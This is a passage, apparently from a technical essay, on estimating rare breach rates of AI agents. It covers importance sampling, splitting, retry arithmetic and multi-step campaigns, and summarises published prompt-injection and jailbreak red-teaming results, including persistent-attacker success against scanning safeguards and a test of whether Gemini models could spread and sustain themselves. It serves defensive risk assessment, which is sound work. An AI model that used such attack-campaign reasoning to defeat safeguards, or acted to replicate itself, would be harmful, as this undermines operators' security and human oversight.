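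Suppose an agent faces one fixed attack and can breach in two ways. It emails a private file to the attacker in 0.01% of runs and uploads the file to a website in 0.09%, so its breach probability is 0.1%. (All these numbers are invented, and the testers don't know them.) The altered version does each of these things 200 times as often, in 2% and 18% of runs. Every breach therefore has a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. In 1,000 runs of the altered version, about 200 end in a breach, and the estimate is

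200 × 0.005 / 1,000 = 0.1%

The standard error is about 6% of the estimate. A direct test would need about 250,000 runs to be as precise.

The method can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the altered version emails the file in 20% of runs but uploads it in only 0.001%. An email now has a weight of 0.0005 and an upload has a weight of 90. About 99% of tests with 1,000 runs will contain no upload and will give an estimate of about 0.01%, a tenth of the true value. In nearly all the others, a single upload will raise the estimate to about 9%. The average over many tests is exactly 0.1%, which is why statisticians call the method unbiased. But an operator who runs one test will probably see about 200 breaches with identical weights, which makes the low estimate look precise.

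Angell and colleagues chose their altered models to keep the weights on the samples from varying too much, and mixed in the original model so that every reply it could give remained possible. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, while a direct test of that size would usually find no harmful replies. But they compared only requests for which direct sampling found at least one harmful reply, and 10,000 direct samples are too few to check estimates for much rarer events. No direct count supports their lowest estimates, some of which are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

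That estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² was for one request to the model Phi-4. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the request 25 times, the estimate for the most dangerous paraphrase was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times as high. A very precise rate for one prompt can therefore be almost useless for predicting the rate for the next. They also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the researchers had split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both halves.

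Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the probabilities of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Their method trains the altered model in small steps, each of which makes the event more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the original and grows if the weights become too uneven. They tested the method mainly on harmless events, such as a particular token appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probabilities another way, down to one in a billion.

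For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, Yang and colleagues needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. On average, 95% of the estimates for an event were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Even including the computation used for training, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. For common events, training uses more computation than it saves. When the event was three common words in a given order, with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling. The two methods used equal computation at a probability of roughly one in 30,000.

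Yang and colleagues warn that similar weights across a sample don't prove that the altered model covers every way the event can happen, as with the missing uploads above. Long runs make this problem worse, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. Agents often produce many more tokens than that in a session.

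Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate instead of using the weights. They blend a model's token predictions with those of a less safe version, measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. In a hypothetical case, a blend that is 60% original complies 10% of the time, and one that is 70% original complies 1% of the time. If each further 10 percentage points divides the rate by ten, the original complies once in 100,000 runs. They found that the logarithm of the rate usually followed a straight line for Qwen 3 4B, but they have no theoretical guarantee that it will.

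Their headline figure, up to 30 times fewer runs, is for sorting requests rather than estimating rates. They took requests that had failed 100 times and separated those that would succeed at least once in 100,000 runs from the rest. A method can sort requests well and still get every rate wrong by the same factor, so this result doesn't show how accurate a loss estimate would be.

### Multilevel splitting

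Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If a run has to pass through stages 1 to k before a breach, then

P(breach) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(breach | stage k)

where the vertical bar means "given that the run has reached".

For example, an agent might open a malicious file, adopt the hidden instruction as a task, look up private data, write a message containing the data and send it. If one in ten of the runs that reach each step completes it (an invented rate), the breach probability is one in 100,000. The tester starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that open the file, copies them to make 1,000 again, and runs those copies through the next step. After five rounds and 5,000 partial runs, the standard error would be about 21% of the breach probability if all the copies behaved independently. A direct test would need about 2.2 million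 runs to match that. In practice, copies of the same run resemble each other, so the error is larger.

The hard part is finding a score that measures how close a run is to a breach. If some breaches begin in low-scoring runs, the tester discards those runs too early and may miss the breaches. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) take the score from the internal state of a model that judges whether replies are harmful. They calculate that for a one-in-100,000 event, splitting needs about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling needs ten million for a relative error of 10%.

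The researchers' estimates of jailbreak rates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks worked 5% to 25% of the time, and the jailbreak rates were low because the researchers multiplied those figures by an assumed share of attackers among users, as low as one in 1,000. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can find a breach that nobody has seen. The method also depends on calibration. On a second type of attack, its error was about 42% before the researchers recalibrated it with labelled examples and 2.93% afterwards.

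Wang and colleagues also prove an "upper envelope", which limits how far the estimate can exceed the true breach probability. If their assumptions hold, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, with 95% confidence. An estimate of one in 100,000 therefore means that the true rate is at least one in two million. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the true rate can exceed the estimate, so despite its name, it doesn't provide the upper bound on the breach rate that an operator needs to limit losses.

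Other researchers are trying to make splitting easier to apply. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and shifts sampling towards partly written replies that seem likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches over prompts and scores them by the severity of the responses, which suits models whose internals the tester can't inspect.

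*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly cuts a reply at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and favours rewrites with unusual scores, then reweights the results. Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, using somewhat more computation than their own method did. It worked for moderately rare events but found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

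### The cost of an estimate of zero

Comparing these methods requires a rule for scoring errors, and the usual rules handle estimates of zero poorly. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. Under squared error, an estimate of zero scores as almost perfect because the difference is so small. Under squared error on a logarithmic scale, the same estimate has infinite error because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity, so a single zero makes a method's average error infinite. In an earlier benchmark, Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real deployment.

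Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate gets 4.8 times the penalty of the high one, if ε is negligible. With α = 2 and ε at a thousandth of the true probability, an estimate of zero gets about 150 times the penalty of one that is ten times too low. Choosing a smaller ε would increase the penalty for zero further.

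The best method depended on α. Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with three older ones on models of one to four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method did best or tied for best when α weighted errors in both directions about equally. When α weighted underestimates more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. Two forms of importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. The true probabilities used for comparison were themselves estimates. At one in a billion, they came from about four observed events, which gives a standard error of 48%.

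Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the error that 95% of estimates stay within. They count an estimate of zero as an infinite error, so a method's measured error is infinite if it returns zero more than 5% of the time. To avoid that, direct sampling needs about 3/p trials, the same number as in the rule of three. The measure suits loss estimates because an estimated breach probability of zero gives an expected loss of zero, however large the exposure or severity.

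### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Range reached in tests | Typical error | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-breach bound | Trial results only | About 3/n, or 0.4% for 720 trials | Too low in at most 5% of tests | Guaranteed bound if trials are i.i.d. |
| Extreme-value forecast (Anthropic) | Token probabilities, or many replies per query | Up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test | 86% within a factor of ten, from 900 to 90,000 queries | Forecast |
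| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | About 10⁻⁴ with a direct check | Close to the result of 10,000 direct samples | Estimate without a bound |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and training | 10⁻⁹, for harmless events | 95% within a factor of about 15, for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ | Estimate without a bound |
| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token probabilities of two versions | About 10⁻⁵ | Tested on sorting requests, not on rates | Forecast |
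| Splitting (Wang and colleagues) | Internal state of the judge, labelled examples | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, including the assumed share of attackers | 2.6%, against references uncertain by 28% | Estimate with a floor but no ceiling |
| Splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal state of the model | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, for single tokens | Varies widely between tokens | Estimate without a bound |

None of the tests in the table involved an agent that uses tools. Most of the methods also need access that only the developer of a closed model has, so the operator of the invented fleet would have to ask the developer to run them.

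### When a forecast can replace the bound

Importance sampling can replace repeated runs of a scenario, but not new scenarios. Suppose Anthropic used it to measure the breach probability in each of the 72 scenarios and found that every one was below one in a billion. The worst-case bound for untested scenarios would still be 4.1%, because the measurements add information only about the tested ones. Splitting has the same limitation when the prompts are fixed. An extreme-value forecast covers untested scenarios, but only by assuming that their risks continue the pattern of the tested ones.

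A forecast can reasonably replace the rule-of-three bound in an expected-loss calculation if it predicts the average breach probability per hostile encounter and the developer has checked it on the same agent and the same kind of breach. To check it, the developer makes forecasts from a small part of the test data, compares them with the rest, and records the errors. The extrapolation to deployment should reach no further than the extrapolations that passed this check. The attacks in deployment also have to resemble those in the test, so the forecast doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

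The loss estimate should include the error found in the check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the forecast for the fleet is one breach in 100,000 hostile encounters and that forecasts were within a factor of ten in 95% of the checks. A cautious operator would then use a rate of one in 10,000. At 1,000 hostile encounters a year, that gives 0.1 expected breaches a year, compared with an upper bound of 4.2 from the 720 trials or 41 from the 72 scenarios.

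The operator may also doubt that the forecast applies at all. With a 5% chance that it doesn't, and 41 breaches a year in that case, the expected number is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 41 = 2.1 a year

Nearly all of this comes from the doubt, as it did in the worst-case mean for the 720 trials. When a decision depends on a guaranteed limit, such as whether an agent meets a release threshold, the operator should keep using the bound and report the forecast beside it.

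## Accounting for retries and multi-step attacks

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

P(breach within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.415% chance of succeeding, which is the upper bound from the 720 trials without a breach, the chance of at least one success is 4% with 10 attempts, 34% with 100 and 98% with 1,000.

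A model that gives no harmful answers when asked once may still give them when asked repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak. It gave no harmful answers when each request was sent once. When they collected 100 replies to each request, always using the same wording, their strict AI grader flagged at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. Some of those may be false alarms, which repeated attempts make more likely.

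Retries don't raise the expected number of breaches if the operator has already counted every attempt as a hostile encounter. The invented fleet has 1,000 hostile encounters a year. With p at 0.415%, the expected number of breaches is 4.2 whether those encounters come from 1,000 attackers who try once or from ten who each try 100 times. The average number of attackers who succeed at least once falls from 4.2 in the first case to 3.4 in the second. An operator who counts attackers therefore needs the retry formula, but applying it to a count of attempts would count the retries twice.

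### The same target or a new one each time

The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, but some scenarios are much easier to breach than others. Suppose 1% of scenarios are breached on 40% of attempts and the rest never are, so the average breach probability is 0.4%. An attacker who picks one scenario at random and tries it 100 times succeeds about 1% of the time, because 99% of scenarios can't be breached. An attacker who picks a new random scenario for each of the 100 attempts succeeds 33% of the time, which matches the formula.

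Jensen's inequality explains the gap. The function 1 − (1 − x)^k is concave in x, so its average over scenarios with different values of x is at most its value at the average x. The simple formula therefore gives an upper bound for an attacker who stays with one scenario, as long as p is the true average or an upper bound on it. Each failure is also evidence that the scenario is resistant, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first.

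For scenarios that nobody tested, the bound on the average rises from 0.415% to 4.1%. Putting 4.1% into the formula gives 34% for ten attempts and 98% for 100. These bounds are right for an attacker who changes scenario each time, but too high for one who repeats the same scenario. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, which amounts to 72 campaigns of ten attempts, and none succeeded. By the usual zero-breach calculation, a ten-attempt campaign against a new scenario therefore has at most a 4.1% chance of success.

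The same reasoning applies to longer campaigns. Let y be the chance that ten attempts at a scenario all fail. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is then y^10. Because y^10 is convex, its average across scenarios is at least the tenth power of the average of y. The average of y is at least 95.9%, so at least 66% of 100-attempt campaigns fail and at most 34% succeed.

| Attempts | Bound if the attacker keeps one scenario | Bound if the attacker changes scenario every time |
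|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 34% |
| 100 | 34% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 98% | practically 100% |

For ten or more attempts, the middle column matches the simple formula with p = 0.415%. That rate is too low for a single attempt at an untested scenario, but it gives correct bounds for campaigns at least as long as the test's series of ten attempts. The calculation still assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent draws from those attackers will use.

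The middle column roughly describes an attacker who keeps sending the same trick to one company's invoice agent, and the right-hand column roughly describes one who sends many different tricks to many companies. Neither covers an attacker who learns from failures, because the chance of success then rises during the campaign. If attempts depend on each other in some unknown way but none has an overall chance of success above p, the operator can use k × p instead of the formula. At 0.415% this gives 4.2% for ten attempts and 42% for 100, so dropping the independence assumption raises the estimate only slightly in short campaigns.

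### Predicting many attempts from a few

A measured distribution of weaknesses would give a better forecast than either extreme. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for estimating jailbreak risk. The tester sends each harmful request to the model perhaps 100 times and counts the successes. SABER then fits a beta distribution, with parameters a and b, to the success rates of the different requests. Because the fit uses the raw counts, a request with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a success rate above zero.

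For large k, the fitted distribution leads to a power law:

P(breach within k attempts) ≈ 1 − c × k^(−a)

where c = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.4/4.4, or 9%. The constant c is 1.69, so the law gives 73% for 100 attempts and 89% for 1,000. The simple formula with p at 9% would give 99.99% for 100 attempts. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by about 2.5, because many requests have success rates close to zero and hold out for a long time.

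The law fails for very small k, giving a probability of −69% at one attempt. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing k with k + b + (a − 1)/2, which gives 9%.

In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. They tested three attack methods on two models, with two graders and 159 requests. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that puts each request's observed rate into the simple formula. The baseline's predictions are too low because it gives any request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding. Here, SABER starts from the measured success rate after 100 attempts and uses its fitted curve only to extend it, which also reduces some of the error when the beta distribution fits poorly.

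The average error makes the task look easier than it is. In six of the 12 combinations, the true rate after 1,000 attempts was above 97%, which leaves little room for a prediction to be too high. SABER's largest error was about six percentage points, when it predicted 82.5% for an attack that reached 88.6%. The extrapolation also covered only a tenfold increase in attempts.

Ranking attacks by single-attempt scores can lead testers to prioritize defenses against a less dangerous attack, because the order can change with retries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse at first than one that adds a machine-written suffix to the request, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffix attack on 75%.

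Single-attempt results for defences can mislead in the same way. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts but failed on 12 of 100 harmful requests when each was tried up to 100 times. The simple formula gives 18%, so it was a tolerable upper bound here.

No single power law can be safely extrapolated to any number of attempts. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that success grows slowly, as a polynomial in the number of samples, when the attacker injects nothing, but can grow exponentially with an injected attack. A curve fitted to the polynomial growth could therefore badly underestimate the exponential growth. The 720 clean trials can't support a SABER forecast, because with no successes the best-fitting beta distribution puts all its weight on a success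 rate of zero, and the method then predicts no breaches for any number of attempts.

### What developers report

Few developers publish success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama, and only Anthropic's showed how success rose with repeated attempts. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

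With p at 4.7%, the simple formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The first figure is nearly right, but the second is much too high. Uneven weaknesses produce this pattern because early attempts breach the weak spots and leave the harder ones. A single beta distribution doesn't fit the row well either, since one that matches the first two figures predicts about 85% for 100 attempts. A power law through the last two figures gives 79% for 1,000 attempts, but this is only a guess because there are no further measurements to check it against.

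Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a different Gray Swan benchmark, built from public competitions, with at most 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Simple formula for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The published 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is rounded too coarsely for the formula, so the last column in that row uses the underlying count of five breaches in 7,124 runs. The formula fits that row well, but five breaches are too few to show whether the weaknesses are uneven. For Opus 5 at 100 attempts, the simple formula gives a rate of 33%, while a power law through the last two figures gives 10%. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the result for 100 attempts.

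Breach rates also vary widely by kind of task, which the averages don't show. Within 15 attempts, attackers breached Fable 5.1 4.1% of the time when it controlled a computer through the screen, 0.3% of the time in coding and practically never when it used other tools. An operator whose agents work through a screen should therefore use 4.1% rather than 1.0%. The gap was even wider for Opus 4.6, an older model. VentureBeat reports that no attack on it succeeded within 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in a graphical one attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

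The Fable 5.1 card also reports breaches both per attempt and per scenario. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, which amounts to a campaign against a fixed target. The simple formula predicts far more breached scenarios than the test found.

| Test | Breach rate per attempt | Simple formula for 200 attempts | Scenarios with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, no scanning | 2.68% | 99.6% | 27 of 40 (68%) |
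| Opus 5, coding, with scanning | 0.39% | 54% | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with scanning | 2.05% | 98% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Opus 5, computer use, no scanning | 0.18% | 30% | 1 of 14 (7%) |

Scanning for injected instructions cut Opus 5's breach rate per attempt by a factor of seven, but cut the number of scenarios with a breach by a factor of only two and a half. Against the stronger version of the attacker, scanning cut the rate per attempt by a factor of five, but all 40 scenarios had a breach within 200 attempts with or without it. A safeguard that fails at random on every attempt mostly delays a persistent attacker, while one that reliably blocks some scenarios protects them however often the attacker tries.

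### What limits the number of attempts

Anthropic calls 200 attempts a deliberately permissive assumption, partly because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Account bans put a probabilistic limit on k. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

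p / [p + d × (1 − p)]

With p at 0.415%, the attacker would succeed 29% of the time if d were 1%, and 4% of the time if it were 10% (both values of d are invented). Without bans, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. If the attacker can open ten accounts, the 4% rises to 34%, so the usefulness of a ban depends mostly on how much money, time or proof of identity a new account requires. The calculation also assumes that the operator is equally likely to notice every failure, but monitoring that catches only clumsy attempts would remove the attackers who were least likely to succeed.

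Rate limits restrict attempts per day, not total attempts. At ten attempts a day, a determined attacker reaches 100 in ten days and 1,000 in 100 days, so the limit helps mainly if someone notices the campaign or fixes the weakness in the meantime. Rate limits help more against attacks with a deadline, such as one that has to redirect a payment before it is sent.

Neither measure does much to stop prompt injections from outsiders. Someone who plants instructions on a web page has no account for the operator to ban. If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, each recipient sees one attempt, so a limit on attempts per user never applies. If the copies work on either all the agents or none, they count as a single attempt, as with the identical emails sent in batches.

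An operator who knows only the average number of attempts per attacker will overestimate how many attackers succeed. Suppose 99% of attackers try once and the other 1% try 901 times. The average is ten attempts, for which the simple formula gives a 4% success rate. In fact, only 1.4% of attackers succeed, and the persistent 1% make up about 70% of the successful attackers. Logs should therefore record how many attempts each attacker makes, which requires linking attempts one person makes under several names.

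### What a failed attempt costs

So far we have assumed that one successful attempt is enough to cause harm. Many harmful tasks take several steps, and the risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models such a task as a series of milestones that an agent must pass in order, with a fixed total number of attempts. After a failure, the agent may return to the start, return to the last checkpoint or keep all its progress.

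Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one in 10% of attempts. If it keeps its progress after each failure, it needs an average of 40 milestone attempts to finish. If a failure sends it back to the start or to a checkpoint at the halfway point, whichever it reached last, it needs 220. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs 11,110, because it must pass all four milestones in a row.

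For m milestones with the same small breach probability p, and a budget of B attempts that is large but still leaves the overall risk low, the chance of finishing is approximately

B × p^m if every failure resets progress

(B × p)^m / m! if the agent keeps its progress

With four milestones, doubling the budget therefore doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

An agent or attacker who has obtained a password usually still has it after the next step fails. Operators can undo some of this progress by ending sessions after a blocked action, wiping the working environment and letting credentials expire quickly. These measures can increase the number of attempts a task takes from dozens to thousands, even though they don't make any single step harder.

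The amount of testing needed depends just as strongly on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many clean runs a tester needs to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent with a million attempts has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing four milestones. The tester needs about 1,200 runs if failures reset all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. When the risk is small, the required number of runs grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts under full reset, with the square root if there is a checkpoint halfway, and in direct proportion if no progress is lost.

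### Ten clean runs at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the model to a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues. The test examined whether two of Google's Gemini models could carry out the steps an AI system would need to spread and sustain itself. One task had four milestones. The testers set up the starting situation for each milestone and ran each Gemini model from there ten times without help. Neither passed any milestone in its 40 runs.

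If the four success probabilities are p₁ to p₄, such a record has probability

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10

Any combination of milestone success rates remains plausible at 97.5% confidence if it gives at least a 2.5% probability of no successes in the 40 attempts. One milestone could have a success rate as high as 31%, but only if the other three rates were zero, and then the agent could never finish. In the dangerous combinations, all four rates are above zero. If they are equal, each can be as high as 8.8%, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 2.5%.

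The probability of passing all four milestones in a row is then 0.088^4, or 0.006%. If every failure resets progress, the agent can finish only with such a run. In B attempts, the run could end on any of B − 3 attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. This bound leaves out the attempts used up by failed runs, since a new run can't begin until the old one has failed. A computer-assisted calculation over all the plausible combinations includes them and raises the limit to 185 attempts.

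If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in B attempts. With each rate at 8.8%, the binomial formula gives a 0.8% chance of finishing within ten attempts and 1.2% within 11. The same 40 clean runs therefore support a campaign risk of at most 1% for 185 attempts if failure resets progress, but for only ten if it doesn't. With those rates, an agent that kept its progress would finish within 185 attempts more than 99.99% of the time.

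An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a full run of the task. With resets, an operator who counts full runs from the start can allow 166. The limits on attempts and on full runs are close because most runs end at the first milestone. They could differ widely for longer tasks with easy early steps, so a report has to state which unit it uses.

These limits assume that the agent doesn't skip a milestone or find another route to the goal, and that its chance at each milestone never exceeds the tested rate, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The test didn't check either assumption. An agent that learns from its failures breaks the second, and so might one that reaches a milestone with more useful information than the testers put into the prepared situation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone tests can underestimate how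 often agents finish whole tasks. The 720 trials avoid this problem because each ran an attack from beginning to end.

### When one hidden cause decides every step

A small example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows that knowing the average rate at each milestone isn't enough to justify multiplying those rates. An agent has two attempts at a task with two milestones, and it keeps its progress. Every attempt succeeds if one hidden fact is true and fails if it is false, and that fact stays the same throughout the campaign.

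Suppose, for example, that in 10% of campaigns (an invented figure) the target company still uses a default password that opens two systems in turn. Testers who start each run afresh will measure a 10% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying the rates gives a 1% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 10%, because an agent that gets through the first milestone is certain to get through the second.

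Because of the same hidden fact, an agent that failed its first attempt would fail the next hundred too, although the simple formula with p at 10% would make success almost certain. When outcomes share a cause, assuming independence overstates the risk if one success out of many attempts is enough, but understates it if the attacker needs every step to succeed. Operators can therefore treat independence as a cautious assumption for retries but not for multi-step attacks.

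Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derived a bound that does without independence. They were interested in systems such as the computers that shut down nuclear reactors, where testers may have access to only one component at a time. The method starts by listing the minimal cutsets, the smallest groups of components that bring the system down if they all fail together. For each group, the tester adds up the failure-free tests of its members. If N is the smallest of these totals, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure probability is

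ln(1/0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

This bound assumes the worst case, in which all the failure probability falls on one cutset. As an invented example, suppose an attack causes a breach only if two safeguards both miss it, and each safeguard stopped all 300 attacks in separate tests. If a single flaw lets the same attacks past both, each safeguard's miss rate equals the breach probability, so any of the 600 tests could have revealed the flaw, and the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. If the misses were independent, the bound would be 0.0025%, 200 times lower. If a miss by either safeguard alone were enough for a breach, the smallest cutset would have only 300 tests and the bound would be 1%.

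Bishop and Povyakalo still assume that the tests represent real use, that one test doesn't affect another and that testers notice every failure. Their method removes the need to know how failures overlap, so it suits AI safeguards built on similar models, for which nobody has a reliable estimate of the overlap.

The bound also applies to one pass through a series of milestones, with "success at a milestone" in place of "failure of a component". For the four milestones with ten clean runs each, N is 40, and at 97.5% confidence the bound is ln(1/0.025)/40, or 9.2%. Multiplying the milestone rates gave 0.006%, about 1,500 times lower. Forty clean runs of the whole task would give the same 9.2%, so dividing a task into milestones reduces the testing needed only if testers can show that no hidden cause links the steps.

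## Accounting for attackers who adapt

An upper bound from a fixed set of attacks applies to attacks chosen in the way the testers chose theirs. Someone who wants to break into the agent chooses differently. Let D(a) be the share of attack a in the test's distribution and q(a) the chance that it causes a breach. The test puts a bound on the average:

p = Σ D(a) × q(a)

If the test never includes attack a, so that D(a) is zero, the attack's success rate q(a) can be anything up to 100% without changing p. Trials from this distribution that end without a breach therefore can't show that q(a) is low, however many are run. They provide little more information about attacks that the testers would rarely include. An attack that always works but makes up one in 10,000 of the test's attacks adds only 0.01 percentage points to p, yet an attacker who knows about it succeeds every time.

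Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That is too harsh if most attackers just copy old attacks, but it's right if they are determined.

### An attack from outside the 72 scenarios

Rehberger's attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, which appeared soon after the clean result, had two versions. According to Crosley, the main version worked in three of five runs, and the other worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warns that these samples are small. But the exact 95% interval for three successes in five runs is 15% to 95%, and even its lower limit is about 35 times the 0.415% bound. If the attack worked only 0.415% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

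Both results can be correct, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. It may also fall outside their category, though that would not change how much money an operator would lose. All 72 were prompt injections, and Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack is not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never follows an instruction from the attacker.

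The criteria for success also differed, but that doesn't explain much of the gap. Trajectory Labs counted only harmful, irreversible actions. Rehberger got his own code to run, and Cyber Security News describes harmless demonstrations such as opening a calculator. But an attacker who can run code on a developer's machine can usually steal data from it too.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, Anthropic considers auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and holds that the real boundary is isolating the agent from the rest of the machine and restricting its network access. Rehberger thinks this reply is hard to reconcile with publicising a 0.00% success rate. Crosley finds the reply honest and objects only to marketing the number as a property of the product. Crosley's view seems right, because the 0.00% describes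 how the models performed against 72 particular scenarios.

### How far adaptation moves the measured rate

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing and tuning their methods for each one. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Two defences that work by changing the prompt had held a benchmark's fixed attacks to success rates as little as 1%, but a tuned search got past both more than 95% of the time. The researchers gave the attacker large computing resources to find out whether an attacker could break a defence at all. A loss estimate also has to consider how much breaking it would cost the attacker.

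Recent commercial models are harder to attack, but their breach rates still depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections by having it attack other models while they learned to resist it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacking model broke into GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios modelled on a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table combines OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, including those in the accompanying paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026), with the results from Trajectory Labs.

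| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Breach rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the public competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in chat messages | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Trajectory Labs scenarios, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs scenarios, without review | 19.03% |
| Strong attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

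The set-ups differ too much to rank the attacks, but a forecast based only on the first row would have been far too low for most of the other rows. Wallace and colleagues say their figure of below 4% overstates how often real attackers would succeed, because the test left out safeguards around the model. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may resist GPT-Red better than it resists an unfamiliar attacker.

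Attacks tailored to one model are also less effective against others. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found for each of nine models and replayed them against the other eight, and many failed. The attacks in the 720 trials were tuned against an older Claude model, so they may have lost effectiveness in the same way.

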